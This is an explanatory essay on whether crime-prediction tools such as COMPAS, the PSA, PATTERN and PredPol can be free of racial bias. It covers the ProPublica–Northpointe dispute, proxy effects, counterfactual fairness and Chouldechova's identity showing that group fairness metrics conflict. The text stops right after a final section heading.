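# Can a crime-prediction model be free of racial bias, and do fairness metrics detect it?

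## Risk scores in criminal justice and what "no racial bias" can mean

Crime-prediction models are statistical tools that estimate how likely a future offence, arrest or missed court date is. Police, courts and prisons use them, and the best-documented examples are American. Some models score people. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial may see the estimated chance of a new arrest, and prison officials may see a similar estimate when they work out how early someone can leave. Other models score places, and police departments use them to choose where officers patrol. Psychologists were already comparing statistical prediction with professional judgement in the 1950s.

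Four systems cover most of the range of crime-prediction tools. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now equivant. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool for pretrial release decisions. The US Department of Justice built PATTERN for federal prisoners after the First Step Act of 2018. PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold police departments forecasts of where crimes would happen.

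### From records to a decision

A crime-prediction model takes facts about a person or place as inputs and returns a risk score, a number that expresses how likely some future event is. The PSA has nine inputs, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's fact sheet for courts, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*: the person's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crime reports, according to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo.

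Developers use past cases to set the weight on each input so that the score tracks a recorded outcome, called the label. The PSA's developers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the tool. The labels were a new arrest before trial, a new violent arrest and a missed court date. PATTERN's label for general recidivism is a return to federal custody or a rearrest within three years of release. This includes rearrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences.

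A model trained on rearrests predicts rearrests, not reoffending, which includes crimes that nobody recorded. Agencies can change the outcome a model is trained to predict. In September 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a version of the PATTERN risk tool that counts reconvictions. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) mentions this as a possible way to reduce racial differences in PATTERN's predictions.

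The same score on the PSA's scale for new arrests, which runs from 1 to 6, can correspond to quite different probabilities in different places. In the first six months after Kentucky's courts adopted the tool in July 2013, 3 per cent of released defendants with a score of 1 had a new arrest before trial, against 23 per cent of those with a score of 6, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014). In New Jersey in 2018, the corresponding shares with new charges were 9 and 53 per cent, according to APPR's *PSA Research*.

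Officials then need a threshold, the score above which they treat a person as high risk. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For men in federal prison, PATTERN's general scale runs from −22 to 109 points, with low ending at 39 and medium starting at 40. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay below medium on both the general scale and a separate scale for violence can earn 15. The Justice Department has moved the thresholds before, and the National Institute of Justice reports that an adjustment reduced the tool's racial impact.

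Other tools leave more discretion to the people who use them. The PSA produces scores but does not recommend release or detention. Local officials write a table that links the scores to conditions of release, and the judge considers the rest of the case before deciding. PredPol marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for each shift and advised officers to "get in the box" in their free time.

### The COMPAS dispute

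In May 2016 journalists at the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black people. Their article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), began with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden got a score of 8 and Prater got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

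Two cases prove little, and the accusation rested on a much larger file, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. Their label was a new arrest within two years. They put the threshold between 4 and 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as higher risk, because Northpointe's own guide told users that supervision agencies take more interest in both. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or White:

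| | Black, low score | Black, medium or high score | White, low score | White, medium or high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

A false positive here is a person who received a medium or high score from COMPAS but had no new arrest. The false positive rate is the share of such people among everyone without a new arrest. It was 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for White defendants (349 of 1,488). A false negative is a person who received a low score but had a new arrest. The false negative rate is the share of such people among everyone with a new arrest. It was 28 per cent for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 per cent for White defendants (461 of 966).

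The columns of the table show a smaller disparity. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59 per cent of the 854 White defendants had a new arrest. Statisticians call equality on this measure predictive parity, and COMPAS comes close to it. The base rates, meaning the share of all defendants in each group with a new arrest, were further apart, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants.

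Northpointe, now called equivant, based its defence on predictive parity. Its *Response to ProPublica* criticises the journalists for using error statistics that "did not take into account the different base rates of recidivism" and rejects "a false conclusion of racial bias". The company also objected to ProPublica's threshold for high risk. ProPublica repeated the count with only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, and the racial gap widened. According to its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Black defendants who committed no new crime were three times as likely as White ones to be labelled high risk under this threshold.

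Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three researchers from outside the company, agreed with it on the main point. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they examined 5,278 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's data, using the methods psychologists use to look for bias in educational and psychological tests. One method measures how well the scores rank people, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.69 for White defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

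They also checked whether White and Black defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate. Among low scorers, 29 per cent of White and 35 per cent of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 per cent for high ones. The authors reported "no evidence of racial bias".

The two sides largely agreed about the arithmetic. When base rates differ, a score that makes mistakes cannot in general have both predictive parity and equal error rates, so each side could cite an accurate figure. They disagreed about what a gap in base rates shows. Flores and colleagues wrote that such gaps describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". This wording allows that part of the gap comes from the system. If it does, the label includes that part, and a score can predict the label well in both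 groups and still reproduce it. Flores and colleagues list their use of new arrests as the label among the limitations of their work.

They also complained that Northpointe designed the recidivism scale for people on probation, while ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. The complaint is fair, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which used the scores before trial.

ProPublica's regression is harder to interpret than its error rates. Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score when age, sex, criminal history, current charge and later recidivism were held constant. But the regression did not control for education or employment, which Northpointe told ProPublica are part of the formula, though it kept the calculations secret. (The full questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*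 (2018) describes most of them as measures of a person's needs that do not enter the risk score.) The remaining gap may come from differences in education and employment, and whether COMPAS would then count as unbiased depends on what one means by bias.

Later work has corrected the data, but the dispute continues. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how the reporters assembled their two-year file, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but the figures of 63 and 59 per cent depend on the overall rate, so they must be too high. Researchers still use the file ten years on. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), for example, uses it and calls arrest "a biased, and therefore flawed, metric for recidivism".

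### Six meanings of the claim

ProPublica and Northpointe were using one word for two properties of a score. Someone who says that a crime-prediction model has no racial bias may have any of six in mind:

1. Race is not an input.
2. Race has no effect on the score.
3. The score predicts the recorded outcome equally well for each group.
4. Errors fall equally on each group.
5. People who behave alike get like scores.
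6. Using the model does not add to racial harm.

Anyone with the list of inputs can check whether race is on it. It is harder to tell whether race affects the score, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. For example, a home address can be a proxy for race in a segregated city. A criminal record may be another, if police stop members of one group more often than members of another for the same conduct. An analyst has to decide which of these indirect links count as an effect of race, and that decision is partly moral.

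Most official validation studies test for equal prediction, which has at least two versions. One is that the score ranks people equally well within each group, as measured by the AUC. Another is calibration within groups, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome whatever the person's race. A tool can do well on ranking and badly on calibration. If every Black defendant's score went up by two points, the ranking among Black defendants would not change, but each score would now overstate their risk.

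Practitioners often define bias in terms of calibration. *Pretrial Assessments*, guidance from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, distinguishes a "disparity", a significant difference between groups in the results of an assessment, from "bias", an inaccurate classification that puts a group at higher or lower risk than its recorded outcomes warrant. On these definitions, a tool that rates twice as many Black people as White people high risk shows a disparity, but no bias if people in both groups are later arrested at the rates their scores predict.

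A defendant may want to know the chance that a person who will have no new arrest gets the worse label. Equal errors means that this chance is the same across racial groups. Equal prediction means that a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of a new arrest in each group, which matters to a judge using the score. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but both measures are calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth.

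A risk score can predict arrests correctly and still treat the same behaviour differently. Suppose two men each commit ten burglaries, and the police make an arrest for one in ten burglaries in the first man's district and two in ten in the second's. The first man has one arrest on file and the second has two. A model that counts arrests will rate the second man higher, and the following year's arrests will match that rating because the police are still catching more burglars in his district. No one can detect this unequal treatment from arrest records alone. That makes it especially hard to support the claim that a model treats the same behaviour equally, which is probably what most people understand "no racial bias" to mean.

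The harm a risk score does depends on how officials use it and on what they would have done without it. New Jersey's courts began using the PSA in January 2017, as part of a reform that nearly ended money bail. APPR reports that the state had 15,006 people in jail in 2012 and 7,937 in 2019, and that Black people still made up 55 per cent of the jail population. Measured by the number of people in jail, harm fell considerably, but a large racial disparity remained. Neither figure isolates the score's effect, because the jail count starts five years before the courts adopted the PSA, and they adopted it alongside the changes to bail.

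### What vendors and agencies have claimed

The PSA's makers have called it neutral in at least two senses. Their fact sheet describes the tool's information as "race- and gender-neutral" and lists race first among eleven things the PSA does not use. This claim about inputs is true. The 2014 report from Kentucky also calls the tool "both racially neutral and gender neutral", but on the grounds that Black and White defendants in the same risk category failed at "virtually indistinguishable rates". This is a claim of equal prediction, and the data mostly support it. In four of the five risk categories, the rates for the two races were at most one percentage point apart, though in the lowest they were 8 and 11 per cent, a relative difference of more than a third.

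Those rates do not support the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's conclusion that the PSA "does not have a discriminatory impact". The tool can add to racial differences in detention even when every category has the same failure rate for both races. This can happen if Black defendants fall into the upper categories more often and judges detain more people from those categories. The report does not compare how many Black and White defendants fell into each category, or how often judges detained them.

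APPR now makes the narrower claim that validation studies show the PSA "to predict well across all racial and ethnic groups". That claim does not rule out unequal error rates. A 2021 study of Lucas County, Ohio, co-written by Lowenkamp from the COMPAS dispute, found that the PSA predicted new arrests equally well for Black and White people but produced more false positives among Black people than among everyone else, even though the tool does not use race as an input. The study also found some problems with calibration by race on the scale for missed court dates.

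Even tests of equal prediction can give conflicting results. In Kane County, Illinois, also in 2021, some accuracy measures favoured Black people and others favoured White people, and the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out that the PSA was equally valid for both. I think a November 2023 study is the most useful entry on APPR's list for anyone who believes validity settles whether a tool is racially biased.

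The researchers varied how many years of a person's criminal history the PSA counts, from one to ten. Shortening the window reduced the number of Black people scored as high risk without reducing the tool's predictive validity. Two versions of a tool can therefore predict equally well but score different numbers of Black people as high risk.

The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review the racial and ethnic neutrality of the risk tool PATTERN. The review published in 2024 covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN ranked people well, with AUC values between 0.745 and 0.776. But it overpredicted general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people, so a Black man was less likely to have a new arrest than a White man with the same score. A December 2021 review found overprediction of 2 to 8 per cent for minority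 prisoners, according to Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022).

On some of the violence scales, the tool instead underpredicts for Black people and Native American men. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* reports these differences and also states that the scores predict recidivism well for all five groups. Both findings are correct, because scores can be accurate within each group and still be calibrated differently between groups. A prisoner whose score is a few points too high may lose the extra five days of credit a month.

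PredPol made the boldest claim with the weakest support, inferring the effects of using its model from the inputs alone. In a text reprinted by the local news site Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2014), the company said that its technology raised no "personal privacy or profiling concerns" because it used no personal or demographic data. The company's blog repeated the point five years later, in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Five Common Myths About PredPol* (2019), and said that the model needed only the what, where and when of each incident. The company claimed that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other predictive systems.

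The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. They found that the fewer White residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there. Over 29 months in Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions for one low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. The complex was in a neighbourhood with six times the city's average share of Black residents. Elgin's deputy police chief called this "bias-by-proxy", and the department stopped using the software.

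PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded that the software mirrored reported crime. If so, the uneven map would be compatible with equal prediction. The Markup's figures cannot rule that out because they include no independent measure of where crime took place. They do show that a model without race data can still spread police attention unevenly. The company's founders had reason to know this, because in a 2018 paper they calculated that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400 per cent more than White ones. They also devised a version that targeted neighbourhoods more evenly, but it predicted later crime reports less accurately, and the company did not adopt it.

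The direction of racial bias in patrols depends on the city and the crime records used. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran a PredPol-type model on Baltimore crime data from 2019 and 2020. The model produced racial bias in patrols, but over 300 simulated days, with all crime records included, police concentrated mostly in White neighbourhoods.

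## Leaving race out of the model and testing whether race affects the score

Almost every crime-prediction model leaves race out. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use, including PredPol, the PSA and COMPAS, and found that none takes race as an input. The usual reason is that, on the mainstream legal view, using race would probably violate the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. Some developers have given up accuracy to comply. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted recidivism, but excluded it because it was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as poverty and poor schools.

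Developers agree much less about whether to use inputs that correlate with race. The US Parole Commission dropped employment and education from its risk tool because both were "heavily correlated with race", while COMPAS uses both. All eight tools use records of past crime in some form.

### How other inputs carry race

An input carries information about race whenever it is more common in one racial group than in another. Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 imaginary defendants, 50 Black and 50 White. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the White defendants have a criminal record, and the model has to predict who will miss a court date. A model that uses only the record gives everyone with a record a score of 82 per cent and everyone else 11 per cent. Two people with the same record get the same score, whatever their race. Yet the average score is 68 per cent for Black defendants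 and 32 per cent for White defendants, because more of the Black defendants have records.

Leaving race out of the model causes part of this gap. In the example, Black defendants miss court more often than White defendants with the same record. Because people with records are more often Black, the weight on a record includes some of that difference when race is left out. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the weight on a criminal record changes from *b* to *b* + *ac*. Here *b* and *c* are the weights on a record and on being Black when the model includes both, and *a* is the share of people with a record who are Black minus the same share among people without one. In the example, the new weight is 0.54 + (0.51 × 0.33), or 0.71, so a record adds 71 points to the score instead of 54. Yang and Dobbie call the extra 17 points a proxy effect.

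They propose two ways to remove it, and in both the developer uses race while fitting the model but not while scoring people. One builds on earlier work by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The developer fits the model with race included, which gives the record its own weight of 54 points, and then scores everyone as if they had the same average value for race. The other is to fit the model on White defendants only and apply the resulting weights to everybody. The first method gives these averages in the example:

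| Model | Average score, White defendants | Average score, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 32% | 68% |
| Race included in fitting, then averaged out | 37% | 64% |

The 27-point gap in the last row comes from the difference in records. Yang and Dobbie do not count it as unwarranted, because their definition of race neutrality covers only the direct and proxy effects of race.

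The average scores in the top row match the rates in the example, where 20 per cent of the White defendants and 80 per cent of the Black defendants miss court. Each step that removes race moves the averages further from those rates, overstating the risk of White defendants and understating that of Black defendants. So a developer who removes the effect of race on the score may have to give up equal prediction, which people also mean by "no racial bias".

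### Proxy effects in New York City

Proxy effects are much smaller in real data. Yang and Dobbie studied 264,379 cases in which New York City police arrested a Black or White man between November 2008 and November 2013 and a judge released him before trial. They built a model to predict missed court dates from inputs similar to the PSA's. The Black men had an average of 2.3 earlier misdemeanour convictions and 1.9 earlier missed court dates, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for the White men.

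A drunk-driving charge acts partly as a proxy for race. Twelve per cent of the White men faced this charge, compared with 4 per cent of the Black men. With race in the model, the charge lowers the predicted chance of missing court by 6.4 percentage points. Without race, it lowers the chance by 7.2 points, because men with this charge are more likely than other defendants to be White.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated a court that releases the half of defendants with the lowest scores. Black men were 76 per cent of the sample. They made up 63.6 per cent of the men released under a model that included race, 69.5 per cent when race was left out, and 70.4 and 70.3 per cent under the two proposals. Yang and Dobbie say their methods "substantially" reduce the number of Black defendants detained, which seems overstated because most of the improvement comes from leaving race out, as existing tools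 already do. The first proposal adds less than one percentage point, or about 1,700 more Black defendants released over five years.

The benefit also shrinks as courts release more people. New York's judges released about 85 per cent of defendants in these years. At a simulated release rate of 90 per cent, the two proposals raise the Black share of those released by 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points. Both predict missed court dates somewhat less accurately than the ordinary race-blind model. New York has since ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so the simulation does not reflect the current bail system.

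Neither method touches the difference in records. Shortening the PSA's criminal history window, as the 2023 study did, is one way to do that.

### When leaving a trait out misjudges people

A model can also put a group at a disadvantage by leaving out group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a woman is usually less likely to commit a violent crime later than a man with a comparable record. Suppose that 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men with the same history go on to commit a violent crime. A tool that leaves out sex scores all 200 people at 20 per cent. That is twice the women's actual rate and a third below the men's, so a judge who relies on the score will be too harsh on the women.

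Wisconsin is one of the places that use separate tools for men and women for this reason. Eric Loomis, a defendant there, argued that COMPAS denied him due process. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court accepted the tool's use of sex, saying that a tool that does not distinguish between the sexes "will misclassify both genders". Loomis had made no equal protection claim about sex.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call the rule against using such traits anti-classification. It requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected trait such as race or sex. The rule costs no accuracy if the trait adds nothing to the other inputs, that is, if

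P(outcome | other inputs, trait) = P(outcome | other inputs).

In the New York data, Black men were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than White men with the same inputs, so a race-blind score will tend to understate Black men's recorded risk. PATTERN's general scale instead overstates the risk of Black prisoners. A developer cannot tell from the list of inputs whether a tool overstates or understates a group's risk, and cannot check after discarding the data on race. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, also argues that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

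The argument for including sex in a model of rearrest does not by itself justify including race, because it assumes that the label measures the same thing for the groups being compared. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and White people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. If the label is rearrest, including race would help the model predict arrests, but part of the weight on being Black would reflect unequal enforcement.

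### Counterfactual fairness

Researchers have also tried to define directly what it means for race to affect a score. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write S(*a*) for the score a person would get if their race were *a*. For a person of race *a* with recorded features *x*, the definition requires

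P(S(*a*) = *s* | *x*, *a*) = P(S(*b*) = *s* | *x*, *a*)

for every possible score *s* and every other race *b*. The definition makes no use of outcomes, unlike the metrics in the next section. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, contrasts it with causal definitions that measure discrimination only at the level of groups.

To apply the definition, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how race and unrecorded background factors produce the recorded features. The analyst first uses a person's record to estimate those background factors, then changes race in the equations and recalculates every feature that depends on it. Finally, the analyst runs the risk tool on the new features and compares the new score with the original. Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the method on predictions of success in law school.

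### What happens to prior arrests

A simpler test is to change a person's recorded race, keep the rest of their data the same, and see whether the score changes. Any tool that doesn't use race as an input will pass, no matter how much the other data reflects discrimination.

Suppose a tool gives 10 points to everyone and 10 more for each prior arrest. A Black man has committed 20 thefts in a city where police make an arrest for three in ten thefts by Black men and one in ten by White men. He has six arrests and a score of 70. What his score would be "if he were White" depends on what else changes:

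| What changes | Thefts | Arrests | Score | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 20 | 6 | 70 | 0 |
| Race and how police treat him | 20 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Race, how police treat him, and the circumstances he grew up in | 10 | 1 | 20 | 50 |

The simple test covers only the top row and finds no effect. Comparing real people with equal records has the same flaw. In this city, a White man with six arrests has committed about 60 thefts, so the comparison matches him with a man who has committed 20 and finds that they get equal scores. ProPublica's regression on COMPAS also held criminal history constant, so it could not detect any discrimination that had affected the defendants' records.

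Yang and Dobbie's methods do not solve this either. If their first method cut the weight on an arrest from 10 points to 8, the Black man's six arrests would still give him 32 more points than a White man gets for two. Yang and Dobbie suggest that fitting the model on White defendants reduces the worry that criminal history reflects discrimination. In this city it could make the problem worse, because White men are arrested once for every ten thefts, so a model fitted on them would treat the Black man's six arrests as a sign of 60 thefts.

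They reply that nobody has a systematic way to correct such records. They know of no government that counts a prior conviction differently for Black and White offenders, and human judges work from the same records. The only real solution they see is to find inputs without this problem. This is a fair defence of their methods against leaving everything to judges, but in making it they concede that a score can pass their test and still carry the effects of unequal policing.

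Counterfactual fairness is a better test because its full definition does not hold arrests fixed. If race affects arrests in the causal model, changing a man's race also changes his number of arrests, and the tool in the example fails the test. But the analyst has to know that police arrest Black men for three in ten thefts and White men for one in ten, and can't calculate those rates from arrest records alone.

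The analyst also has to choose between the second and third rows of the table, and more data would not settle that choice. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the test has no meaning until someone decides which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Someone who thinks a risk score should exclude only the effects of discrimination by the police will choose the second row, while someone who thinks it should also exclude the effects of segregated housing and poor schools will choose the third.

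### Whether race can vary on its own

Some critics doubt that the question "what if he were White?" makes sense. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, also in the California Law Review, argues that many so-called proxies for race are the criteria officials relied on to assign people a race in the first place. In the late nineteenth century, the US census told enumerators to record people of mixed Native American and White ancestry as White if they lived among White people and shared their "habits of life", and as Indian if they lived among Indians. American courts considered hair texture, ancestry and religion. If neighbourhood is part of what made someone Black or White, an analyst cannot remove race from neighbourhood and treat what is left as neutral. The article directs this argument at methods like Yang and Dobbie's, but it applies equally to a causal model in which the analyst changes a person's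 race and holds their other traits fixed.

Defenders can reply by asking the narrower question of whether an officer who saw the same theft would have made an arrest if he had thought the thief was White. This question, which corresponds to the second row of the table, is about the officer's conduct, so it makes sense whatever race ultimately is. However, the test then covers only discrimination by the police, not disadvantages that came earlier.

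### Whether the test reduces to equal scores

A separate objection is that causal modeling adds very little. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. They add that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple methods beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. If they are right, a counterfactually fair risk tool must give Black and White defendants the same average score even if the two groups' conduct differs.

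*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. There is good reason to doubt it in criminal justice, because equal score distributions do not protect individuals. A tool could rank White defendants from least to most dangerous and Black defendants in the reverse order, and both groups would still have the same spread of scores. Rosenblatt and Witter, who argue for the equivalence, recommend that algorithms preserve the order of people within each group, which would rule out such a tool.

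Inferring equal group averages from fair treatment of each person also requires assuming that the background factors in the causal model have the same distribution in both groups. Court data can easily violate this assumption because they cover only people whom the police have arrested. If police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, White defendants will on average have done more to be arrested. A score based only on conduct would then be higher on average for White defendants, even though changing a person's race would not change their score.

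## The standard group fairness metrics and why they conflict

Group fairness metrics need only each person's prediction, recorded outcome and group, whereas counterfactual tests need a causal model of how race affects a person's record. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on group fairness metrics.

In the formulas below, *Y* is the recorded outcome, 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. *Ŷ* is the tool's classification, 1 for high risk and 0 for low. *S* is the risk score, written as a probability, and *G* is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1) is the share with a new arrest among people labelled high risk.

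### Four metrics

Demographic parity requires a tool to label the same share of each group high risk:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

COMPAS is far from demographic parity. At the threshold ProPublica used, it labelled 59 per cent of the Black defendants and 35 per cent of the White defendants high risk. The formula for demographic parity does not contain *Y*, so an analyst can check it without outcome data. Error rates need reliable outcomes, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that these are not always available. But a tool that picks people at random also has demographic parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova finds the criterion hard to justify for predicting recidivism, though it may suit hiring or admissions, where the law sometimes requires proportional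 shares.

Error rate balance consists of two equations, one for each kind of mistake:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*)

P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*)

The first equation makes the false positive rates equal, and the second does the same for the false negative rates.

Predictive parity reverses the question and starts from the classification:

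P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *b*)

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV). When the two are equal, Black and White defendants labeled "high risk" have the same chance of a new arrest.

Calibration within groups applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score *s* and every group *a*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *a*) = *s*

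This is stricter than Chouldechova's definition, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same arrest rate in every group. Only Chouldechova's definition can apply directly to COMPAS, because COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, even though *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, puts the two criteria in one family called sufficiency. Suppose a calibrated tool labels everyone with a score above 50 per cent high risk. In one group, half of the high-risk people have a score of 60 per cent and half have 90 per cent, so 75 per cent of them will be arrested again. In the other group, nine in ten have a score of 60 per cent and one in ten has 90 per cent, so 63 per cent will be arrested again. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)*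 (2021) show that calibration guarantees predictive parity only if the scores above the threshold are also distributed in the same way in both groups.

A small example satisfies both of these metrics and fails the other two. Groups A and B have 100 people each, the tool gives only two scores, and everyone with the higher score counts as high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% (new arrests) | 75 (45) | 25 (15) |
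| People with a score of 20% (new arrests) | 25 (5) | 75 (15) |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share labelled high risk | 75% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |

Among people who will have no new arrest, those in group A are four times as likely to be called high risk as those in group B. Yet each score exactly matches the rate of new arrests among the people who receive it. Moving the threshold is unlikely to help in examples like this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score with the same two base rates, and the gap between the groups persists across the whole range of thresholds.

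### Chouldechova's identity

An equation that Chouldechova published during the COMPAS dispute explains the pattern. It follows from counting the people in a single group.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Then *pN* of them will have a new arrest and (1 − *p*)*N* will not. The tool catches everyone in the first set except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is

TP = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

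The number of false positives is the false positive rate times the size of the second set:

FP = (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR

The PPV is TP / (TP + FP), the share of correct classifications among all the high-risk ones. The share of wrong ones is 1 − PPV, so the number of false positives for each true positive is

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Multiplying both sides by TP and putting in the first two expressions gives

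(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by (1 − *p*)*N* leaves the identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, and the false positive rates must differ with it. A tool therefore cannot have both predictive parity and error rate balance when base rates differ. (The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that makes no false positives at all.)

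ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *p* | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| FNR | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FPR, the product of the last three rows | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The last row is the disputed gap of 45 against 23 per cent. Recovering it from the identity is no evidence for or against COMPAS, since any table of this kind satisfies the identity. The separate factors are more informative. The first is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants, so with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates their false positive rate would have been 63 per cent higher, but it was 91 per cent higher. Among defendants who went on to a new arrest, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black than of white defendants, which widened the gap, while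 the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it. Different base rates made some imbalance unavoidable under predictive parity, but they did not alone determine its size.

Chouldechova lists three alternatives, each of which leaves a different measure unequal. First, a developer could keep the PPVs equal and equalize the false positive rates. For COMPAS this would mean raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to around 70 per cent, a large loss of accuracy. Second, the developer could keep the PPVs equal and equalize the false negative rates, which would leave the false positive rates unequal. Third, the developer could equalize both error rates and let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different threshold for each race. Chouldechova thinks this third option may be the best choice in some cases.

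Under the third way, error rates are equal, so the identity requires the odds of a new arrest among people labelled high risk to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. If 55 per cent of the high-risk White defendants had a new arrest, 67 per cent of the high-risk Black defendants would. That gap is 12 percentage points, compared with four for COMPAS. A judge who knew about the gap would have reason to interpret "high risk" differently depending on the defendant's race.

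### The same conflict for scores

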